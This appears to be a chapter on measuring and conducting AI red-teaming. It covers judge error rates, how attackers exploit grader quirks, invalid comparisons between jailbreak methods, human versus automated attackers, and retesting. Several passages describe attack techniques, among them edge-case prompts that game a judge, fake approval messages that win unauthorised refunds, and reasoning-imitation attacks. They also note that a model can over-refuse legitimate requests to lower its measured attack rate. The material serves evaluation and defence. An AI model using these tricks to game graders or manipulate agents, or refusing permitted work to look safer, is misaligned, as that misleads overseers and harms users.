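### The judge-error formula

Let *a* be the true success rate over attempts. The judge's true positive rate, or TPR, is the share of real successes that it detects. Its false positive rate, or FPR, is the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. Real successes make up *a* of all attempts, and the judge detects a share TPR of them. Failed attempts make up the other 1 − *a*, and the judge flags a share FPR of those. Adding the two gives

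expected measured rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Suppose that an attack succeeds in 2% of attempts, and that the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. In 10,000 attempts:

- 200 attempts really succeed, and the judge detects 180 of them.
- 9,800 attempts fail, and the judge counts 490 of them as successes.

The judge reports 670 successes, a measured rate of 6.7%. Only 180 of the 670, or about 27%, are real.

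The same judge would work well if attacks often succeeded:

| True success rate | Measured rate | Share of reported successes that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 95% |
| 20% | 22.0% | 82% |
| 2% | 6.7% | 27% |
| 0.2% | 5.2% | 3% |

As a target becomes safer, a growing share of the reported successes are the judge's mistakes. A developer who cut the true rate from 2% to 0.2% would see the measured rate fall only from 6.7% to 5.2%, and might conclude that the work had achieved little.

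### Why automation makes rare failures harder to count

A person who tries 50 attacks by hand will usually read every reply, but nobody reads 10,000. More attempts reduce the random error in the measured rate but not the judge's bias. In the example, the 95% confidence interval after 10,000 attempts would be narrow, from about 6.2% to 7.2%, but the true rate of 2% would be far outside it.

Repeated tries at the same goal make the problem worse, because a goal usually counts as broken if any try succeeds. By the formula for repeated attempts, a judge with a false positive rate of 5% would record at least one false success on 92% of goals within 50 tries, even if the target never failed. This figure assumes that the judge's errors are independent, which they often aren't, but the effect does occur in practice.

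*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared an automatic judge's verdicts with human labels. The researchers ran five attack methods on four open models and kept only the replies that the judge had marked as harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these replies and found that 1,437, or 22%, were harmful. In one comparison, an attack that makes many slightly altered attempts had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false successes and the lowest afterwards.

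Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced sample of these replies. That result applies to difficult cases, since the first judge had already removed most of the obvious refusals, but these cases determine the success rate when real failures are rare.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

*a* = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

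When successful attacks are rare, a small error in the judge's estimated false positive rate (FPR) can greatly change the estimated success rate. If the measured rate is 6.7%, an FPR of 4% implies a true rate of 3.1%, while an FPR of 6% implies 0.8%. Estimating an FPR near 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 human labels of failed attacks. It would be less work for people to read the 670 reported successes and check a random sample of the other replies for misses.

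Gao suggests the simpler correction of multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real. This works only if the precision was measured on the same test. The HarmBench classifier's precision was 84% on Gao's replies, nearly half of which were harmful. With the same error rates and a true success rate of 2%, its precision would be about 11%.

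The judge's error rates can also change between samples. In the MLCommons study, the judge flagged 37.9% of harmless replies in the calibration set. By the formula, even a perfectly safe system should have a measured rate of at least 37.9%. But across the benchmark, the measured rate was 11.08% for unaltered requests and 18.65% for jailbreaks. The judge must have flagged far fewer harmless replies in the full run, probably because more of them were plain refusals. Testers should therefore check the judge on a random sample from the run they are reporting.

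### How attackers exploit a judge

An attacker that learns from a judge also learns the judge's mistakes. *GPT-Red* calls one group of these attacks "edge case" prompts. One of them is the request for a reply in Chinese under a ban on emojis and symbols, which works in four steps:

1. The developer writes a rule with a purpose, presumably to keep decorative characters out of replies.
2. A program checks a rough version of the rule and treats Chinese characters as forbidden symbols.
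3. The attacker asks for something that the program forbids but the developer probably doesn't mind.
4. The target complies, the attacker earns the full reward, and training makes similar requests more common.

The reply arguably breaks the rule's wording but not its purpose. *GPT-Red* also describes an attack on a rule that every reply must be valid JSON, a strict data format. The attacker asked for at least 50 levels of nested brackets, relying on the target to lose count. A malformed reply would break the rule, but it would be evidence that the model counts badly, not that it obeys people without authority.

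Edge cases can also distort the evaluation of a defender. One of the sets OpenAI used to measure GPT-5.6's resistance to direct injection came from an attacker that specialised in edge cases. A higher score on that set could be partly due to the model learning the grader's quirks. A model that refused to write Chinese would pass the emoji test but be less useful.

The shop could make the same mistake by counting any reply that mentions a discount above 10% as a success. If an attacker asked whether a rumoured 40% discount was real, and the assistant correctly answered that the shop offers no 40% discount, the judge would record a success. The attacker could repeat the question thousands of times with different numbers. Checking the price in the order system would prevent these false successes.

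Even attacks that don't use a judge during their search can benefit from the judge's errors if the tester later uses it to identify successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* followed several attacks as they progressed and found that human ratings of the replies' harmfulness did not consistently rise. Some of the apparent progress in such attacks may therefore come from the judge's errors.

Judges can also make the opposite error and miss a harmful answer when harmless text surrounds it. Gao added such text to replies that each judge had correctly marked as harmful. With the language-model judges, 57% to 100% of replies had at least one version that reversed the verdict, compared with only 3.4% with the classifier. However, an attack that used the classifier's parameters reversed 21 of 30 verdicts. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that even a commercial judging platform from Alibaba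 could be manipulated.

A target model may apologise and then comply, which can mislead a judge even when nobody is deliberately attacking it. In Gao's tests, an opening refusal reversed 39% to 88% of the language-model judges' verdicts. A developer who trained a model to apologise more often could therefore lower the measured attack success rate without making the model safer.

Using one judge to guide the attacker and another to give the final score helps, but judges often make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a judge's accuracy fell as low as 17% on replies that all the other judges got wrong. A person should therefore read some of the attacks judged successful, starting with the type the attacker repeats most.

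### Invalid comparisons

Two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which a method called generation exploitation succeeded on 89% of goals and GCG on 31%, both against Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation exploitation sent the same request under 49 combinations of text-generation settings and sampled eight replies from each, or 392 in total. A scoring model then picked the most promising reply for the judge. GCG searched for a suffix over 500 steps but sampled only one reply, using the final suffix.

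If each reply has a 1% chance of achieving a goal, the chance of achieving it at least once in 392 tries is 98%. Comparing a method given 392 tries with GCG given fewer therefore can't show which is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 tries as well, using suffixes from different stages of its search.

Another test measured how much repetition achieves without any attack method. It sent the 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues' jailbreak comparison, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat and sampled 50 replies to each at a temperature of 2.0, a high setting that makes replies more random. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the prompts. In the original study, the best jailbreak reached 88% with about 50 tries, and most of the others were below 60%.

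The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. The 83% probably overstates the danger, because many of the prompts were not clear violations and each of the 50 tries gave the judge another chance to record a false success. But the jailbreaks used the same prompts and similar numbers of tries. Anyone who proposes a new method should show that it beats plain resampling with an equal number of tries.

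Researchers do not name their measures consistently. Some use "Top-1" for the share of goals on which at least one of several attacks works, while others use it for the success rate of the best single attack. If one template works on half the goals and another works only on the other half, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

Equal numbers of tries are still not enough if the judge's errors differ between targets. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that are equally easy to attack. The judge has the same overall accuracy on both, but makes different kinds of error. The detection and false positive rates below follow from the other figures:

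| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Real successes detected | 76% | 90% |
| Failed attempts counted as successes | 16% | 30% |
| Expected measured rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks much less safe only because the judge flags more of its replies, whether or not they are harmful. Something similar has happened with real models. One research team found that both of its judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe reply as harmful. The team's ranking of two other Claude models also depended on the judge. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language-model judge gave 64% and 36%.

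Attack methods can also differ in how they affect the judge. In the MLCommons benchmark, three large models gave fewer unsafe replies to jailbreaks than to the plain requests. The models may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the altered prompts, or the judge may have failed to decode their replies. Maple and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations from their results. Reading a sample of each model's replies would help.

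### What a report must state

A reader needs enough detail to work out what a success rate measures. For the shop's refund test, a report could include:

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Where they came from, how many there were and how much weight each had | 12 refund violations from the shop's policy, equally weighted |
| Tries per goal | The limit, and whether the rate counts attempts or goals | Five conversations per goal, with the rate over goals |
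| Judge | Its version, exact instructions and error rates for each target | Payment records, which classified all 40 planted test cases correctly on both versions of the assistant |
| Target | Model version, settings, instructions, tools and active safeguards | The March assistant with its normal settings and refund tool |
| Invalid runs | How many there were, why, and whether the rate includes them | Three crashes, repeated and left out of the rate |
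| Legitimate requests | How many the target wrongly refused | 2 of 100 permitted refunds |

The judge's instructions need to be exact because small choices about how to classify replies can change the result. For example, a target might respond to a question about stealing card data by explaining how to protect it. When Bin Safi classified such replies as evasions instead of refusals, the non-refusal rate measured by one judge rose by 8.9 percentage points, but the share of replies that gave the requested harmful information barely changed. Bin Safi therefore recommends reporting both rates.

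Target settings matter because random variation in the target's replies gives an attacker more chances to succeed, as the resampling experiment showed. Evaluators should also report whether the attacker used the target to develop the attack. In the MLCommons benchmark, one of the tested models was also used in generating an attack and choosing the attack settings, which may have made that model look less robust.

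Judges also vary between runs. *The Great Pretender* (2026) studies how the judge's temperature and the number of evaluations affect results. When Bin Safi ran one judge three times on the same 900 replies, its verdicts differed on 12.1% of them, but the overall success rate changed by only 0.4 percentage points. In a test with 20 replies, such errors would be much less likely to cancel out.

An attack's success rate depends on whether invalid runs are counted. If eight of 100 runs succeed and 20 others crash before the attack reaches the target, the success rate is 8% of all runs or 10% of valid ones. The second figure is a better estimate of the attack's strength, but only if the crashes are unrelated to how the target handles attacks. Reporting all three counts lets readers calculate either rate.

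Finally, a target model can lower its attack success rate by refusing more requests of all kinds. Maple and colleagues note that developers may train models to reject any prompt that looks like a jailbreak, even when its content is harmless. Suppose a new version of the shop's assistant cuts unauthorised refunds from 4% of attack attempts to 1%, but wrongly refuses 12% of permitted refunds instead of 2%. The shop has far more honest customers than fraudsters, so the new version could do more harm than good.

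## Dividing the work between people and machines

In two direct comparisons, automated attackers broke more targets than people did. Both measured how well each side achieved a preset goal. But a test also needs someone to choose the goals, decide how serious each failure is and check that the fixes work.

### The Crucible comparison

Crucible is a free platform run by the security company Dreadnode, where anyone can practise attacking language models. In a typical challenge, a model guards a secret and the user tries to extract it. Users can type into a chat window or write a program that sends prompts for them. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. They counted how often a user who tried a challenge eventually solved it:

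| Approach | User-challenge pairs | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Manual only | About 6,300 | 47.6% |
| Any automation | 347 | 69.5% |
| Automation only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Both manual and automated sessions | 187 | 63.1% |

The users chose their own methods, which makes the gap hard to interpret. Someone who can write an attack program probably knows more about language models than a casual visitor. But people also had more reason to automate the harder challenges, which would lower the automated success rate. Automation had the higher solve rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, so differences in difficulty don't explain the gap, although only a handful of users automated some of those challenges.

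Automated sessions also involved far more attempts, averaging 472.5 compared with 8.0 for manual ones. The researchers inferred whether a session was automated or manual mainly from the user's behaviour, and their starting rules labelled any session with ten or fewer requests as manual. A visitor who typed three messages and left would therefore usually count as a failed manual session.

Manual users who succeeded took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated users. Mulla and colleagues warn that this comparison is biased too, because users have little reason to automate a challenge they can solve by hand in two minutes.

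The Crucible study recommends that people devise the strategy and software explore variations on it. The advice is sensible, but the study's success rates don't support it, because users who combined manual and automated attacks did worse than those who only automated. Perhaps many of the users who combined them turned to automation after failing by hand. People also wrote or set up the automated attacks, so the study mostly compares people who used software with people who didn't.

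### GPT-Red and human contestants

GPT-Red, OpenAI's trained attacker, devises its attacks without a person guiding each one. OpenAI recreated scenarios from the public prompt injection contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The paper *GPT-Red* reports that the attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

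Much of this gap seems to come from GPT-Red's ability to query the target repeatedly. GPT-5.5, which had no special red-team training, did about as well as people at writing attacks without querying the target. It did much better with query access, and GPT-Red did better still. Developers can allow the same access when testing their own models, so they can use this advantage in practice.

For the comparison, OpenAI took contest scenarios that contained a human-written attack, removed that attack and had the models write new ones. If the 13% describes single human attacks, it is weak evidence of what a crowd could do. Twenty independent attacks, each with a 13% chance of success, would succeed at least once 94% of the time.

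Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, give two general reasons why human and automated attackers are difficult to compare. First, an open contest attracts both experts and beginners, so the average success rate across all entrants can understate how well the experts perform. Second, an attempt takes a person far longer than it takes a machine. An automated attacker might need a hundred times as many attempts and still finish sooner, so comparing the number of attempts can be just as misleading.

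For the shop, a fairer measure would be the cost per distinct flaw, counting wages for people and computing for machines, but neither study reports it.

*GPT-Red* also cautions that the result does not mean the model is better than people at everything, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it missed.

### The case for keeping people

The strongest argument for human testers concerns the choice of goals. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) objects to inferring that "automation is replacing people" from "the automated attacker wins on Crucible". It describes a "threat-model coverage gap", the distance between the population a tester had in mind and the one that uses the system. One parallel it draws is with medical trials that excluded women. Such a trial could be well run and still not show how a drug affects women. Similarly, if the shop's attacker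 writes only in English, even a million attempts would not test how the system treats the shop's Polish-speaking customers.

People can also notice failures that nobody had listed in advance. Ahmad and colleagues report that human testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. An automated attacker rewarded only for a fixed list of goals would have received no reward for reporting this.

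Machines also produce new attack techniques. An early version of GPT-Red produced an attack that imitates the target's private reasoning, and another research team independently found the same attack at around the same time. People's advantage is more likely to be in recognising new kinds of harm than in inventing attacks, though the evidence is a few examples and not a controlled comparison.

Some failures involve no attacker. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reports that Microsoft's red team plays both deliberate attackers and ordinary users who run into problems by accident. A test that only simulates fraud would miss a shopper who misreads the returns page and receives a wrong refund.

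Judging the results also takes expertise. Padmakumar and colleagues would have preferred human evaluation of their attacker, but say that for many of its technical goals, a specialist would have to decide whether a violation is actually harmful. They did not deliberately train or test the attacker in languages other than English.

Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, make a broader case by comparing red-teaming with content moderation, the work of removing harmful posts from online platforms. They argue that platforms automated moderation mainly to process more posts at lower cost, which may have increased the pressure on the remaining moderators. The software also removed permitted pictures of breastfeeding and missed hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar. They want red-teaming tools to protect three things:

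- Proficiency: tools should help testers become more skilled, for example with training material that grows gradually more disturbing.
- Agency: testers should keep the decisions that need judgement, while software handles the obvious cases.
- Adaptability: some testing should stay specific to a community or profession, even if it can't scale.

This argument rests on an analogy and has not been tested by experiment. Its claim that scalable methods rely on broad, predefined strategies is also out of date, because GPT-Red tailors its attacks to the model it faces. The point about context holds up better, because an attacker can adapt perfectly to a target and still not know what a particular community would find harmful.

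### The case against relying on people

Srivastava and colleagues summarise the usual objections to manual testing: it is slow, uses a lot of resources, varies from tester to tester and misses some kinds of attack. OpenAI adds that human exercises cannot produce enough varied attacks to train a robust model.

Capable testers are also getting harder to find. Kahn (2026) interviewed Matt Fredrikson, the head of Gray Swan, for *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. When the company's contests began in September 2024, clever entrants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected chatbots within about a day, and the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking agents now takes much more technical skill, and Fredrikson says fewer people are able and willing to do it. Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that people will find fewer jailbreaks as models improve,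 though their forecast is shaky.

Red-teaming can also harm testers by exposing them to violent or abusive material for hours at a time. Automation reduces this exposure but doesn't end it. Feffer and colleagues encountered accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they read a selection of their automated results.

Most of these objections are about writing attacks by hand. They are good reasons not to pay people to write thousands of refund requests for the shop, but they do much less to justify letting software decide which refunds matter.

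Leading developers still pay people to attack models. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored Gray Swan's autumn 2026 contest, which offered $300,000 in prizes. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the contest as the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far. NIST calls such competitions "a unique way" to assess security under adversarial pressure. OpenAI says it will continue human and third-party testing alongside GPT-Red, its automated attacker.

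### How instructions steer an automated search

Even a fully automated attacker starts from instructions that somebody wrote, and the experiment by Feffer and colleagues shows how much each feature of the wording mattered. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises for human testers, run by organisations such as Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three types of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave

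5 templates × 3 types of harm × 3 levels of detail = 45 versions

For each version, the same attacker model wrote 100 prompts against each of five targets and refined them with PAIR. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave valid results. A single judge model scored them all. The success rates over valid attempts were:

| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly, by subcategory, or by specific example | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
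| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With or without examples of attacks or harm | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With or without a definition of harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |

Some effects are larger than the averages. With GLM-5.2, the largest target, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only "physical harm", but 5.3% when they named a specific, severe harm. The model probably refused the specific requests more often. A tester who wants a high success rate would choose the broad wording, but one who needs to know about the specific harm has to name it and accept the lower rate.

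In the statistical model, switching to another type of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, and switching to another target model changed them by about 1.31. These estimates are rough because they are based on only three types of harm and five targets, but they suggest that the type of harm testers ask for can matter nearly as much as which model they test.

The results for examples and definitions are weaker because Feffer and colleagues did not add or remove these features separately, so other differences between the five templates could explain the gaps. The patterns were similar when a frontier model served as both attacker and target, which makes them less likely to be a quirk of one small attacker. However, all the simulated testers were language models, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to the same instructions.

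The study also measured success rates, not the number of distinct flaws. Instructions with examples might lead the attacker to repeat what the examples show. Whatever the cause, testers should publish the instructions or at least describe them.

### A workable division

People and software are good at different parts of a test, so the shop could divide its own test like this:

| Stage | Who does it | For the shop |
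|---|---|---|
| Scope | Experts | Staff who handle refunds and fraud write the goals and say what a customer can access |
| Severity | Experts, before the run | Severe means a loss above $100 or a leak of another customer's data |
| Search | Software | The attacker makes 10,000 attempts, and the payment records identify unauthorised refunds |
| Review | Experts | They read every severe finding and a random sample of everything else |
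| Repair and retest | Developers, then a separate tester | Developers fix the cause, and the tester uses attacks that the developers have not seen |

Setting severity levels in advance makes it harder to play down an awkward result later. It also lets software sort the findings, although experts should watch for serious failures that the levels do not cover.

Suppose a run of 10,000 attempts produces 1,000 reported successes, 40 of them severe. The experts read those 40, a random 100 of the other 960, and a random 300 of the 9,000 attempts that the judge recorded as failures. At a dollar per item, this costs $440, compared with $10,000 for reading everything. The last sample matters because the list of severe findings would not include a severe successful attack that the judge missed.

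If all 300 recorded failures are genuine, the experts can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the failures the judge recorded were actually successes. That could still mean up to 90 missed successes. If the experts find even one severe miss, they should read more attempts of the same type before relying on the results.

The reviewers need to know the field and the customers' languages. Few companies employ enough people who do, and Microsoft has concluded that it doesn't either. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) announced Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance in July. Microsoft has given unrestricted funding to 18 university laboratories across six continents, and is building a network of specialists in particular languages, regions and types of attack who can join its tests directly. The announcement gives no results yet, so it doesn't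 show how well the approach works.

OWASP's October 2026 manual also treats the attack as one part of a longer process. Its eight phases continue after exploitation with persistence (whether an attacker can keep their access), impact assessment, reporting and remediation. Software is best suited to exploitation, while impact assessment depends heavily on knowing the business. A separate OWASP guide, *AI security testing*, allows manual or automated tests and ends with a retest after the fixes.

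### Retesting with attacks held back

A retest that uses the same attacks the developers studied can only show that those attacks no longer succeed. The tester should therefore set some attacks aside before the developers start on fixes, and how they are chosen matters.

In the earlier example, 690 of the 1,000 successful attacks on the shop's assistant were chat messages claiming that an employee had approved the request, and 130 used a fake approval email. If the tester split these 820 attacks at random between the developers and the retest, the developers would see plenty of both kinds. Training the assistant to distrust those two tricks could then give it a perfect score on the retest without fixing the cause.

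It is better to give the developers the chat messages and hold back all the emails. If the chat messages stop working but 60 of the 130 emails still succeed, the assistant has learned to reject one kind of claim and still approves refunds without checking. OpenAI similarly held back attacks and tasks from GPT-5.6's training.

A complete retest has four parts:

1. Rerun the attacks that the developers saw, to confirm that the fix works at all.
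2. Run the held-back attacks, to see whether it covers other methods.
3. Start a new search against the repaired system, since the Rainbow Teaming experiment showed that a model can resist held-back prompts and still fail against new ones.
4. Send legitimate requests, to check that the assistant still grants permitted refunds.

Outside attacks make the second part more independent. Dziemian and colleagues turned their contest into a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks covering 41 harmful behaviours. They keep most of the attack texts private and offer to run the full benchmark on request, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers. But they also gave each participating laboratory the complete attack data for its own models to support robustness research. A laboratory that trains on those attacks can no longer use them as a held-out test.

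The shop has the same problem on a smaller scale. Once its developers have read the fake emails to work out why the first fix failed, the tester needs different attacks for the next retest.
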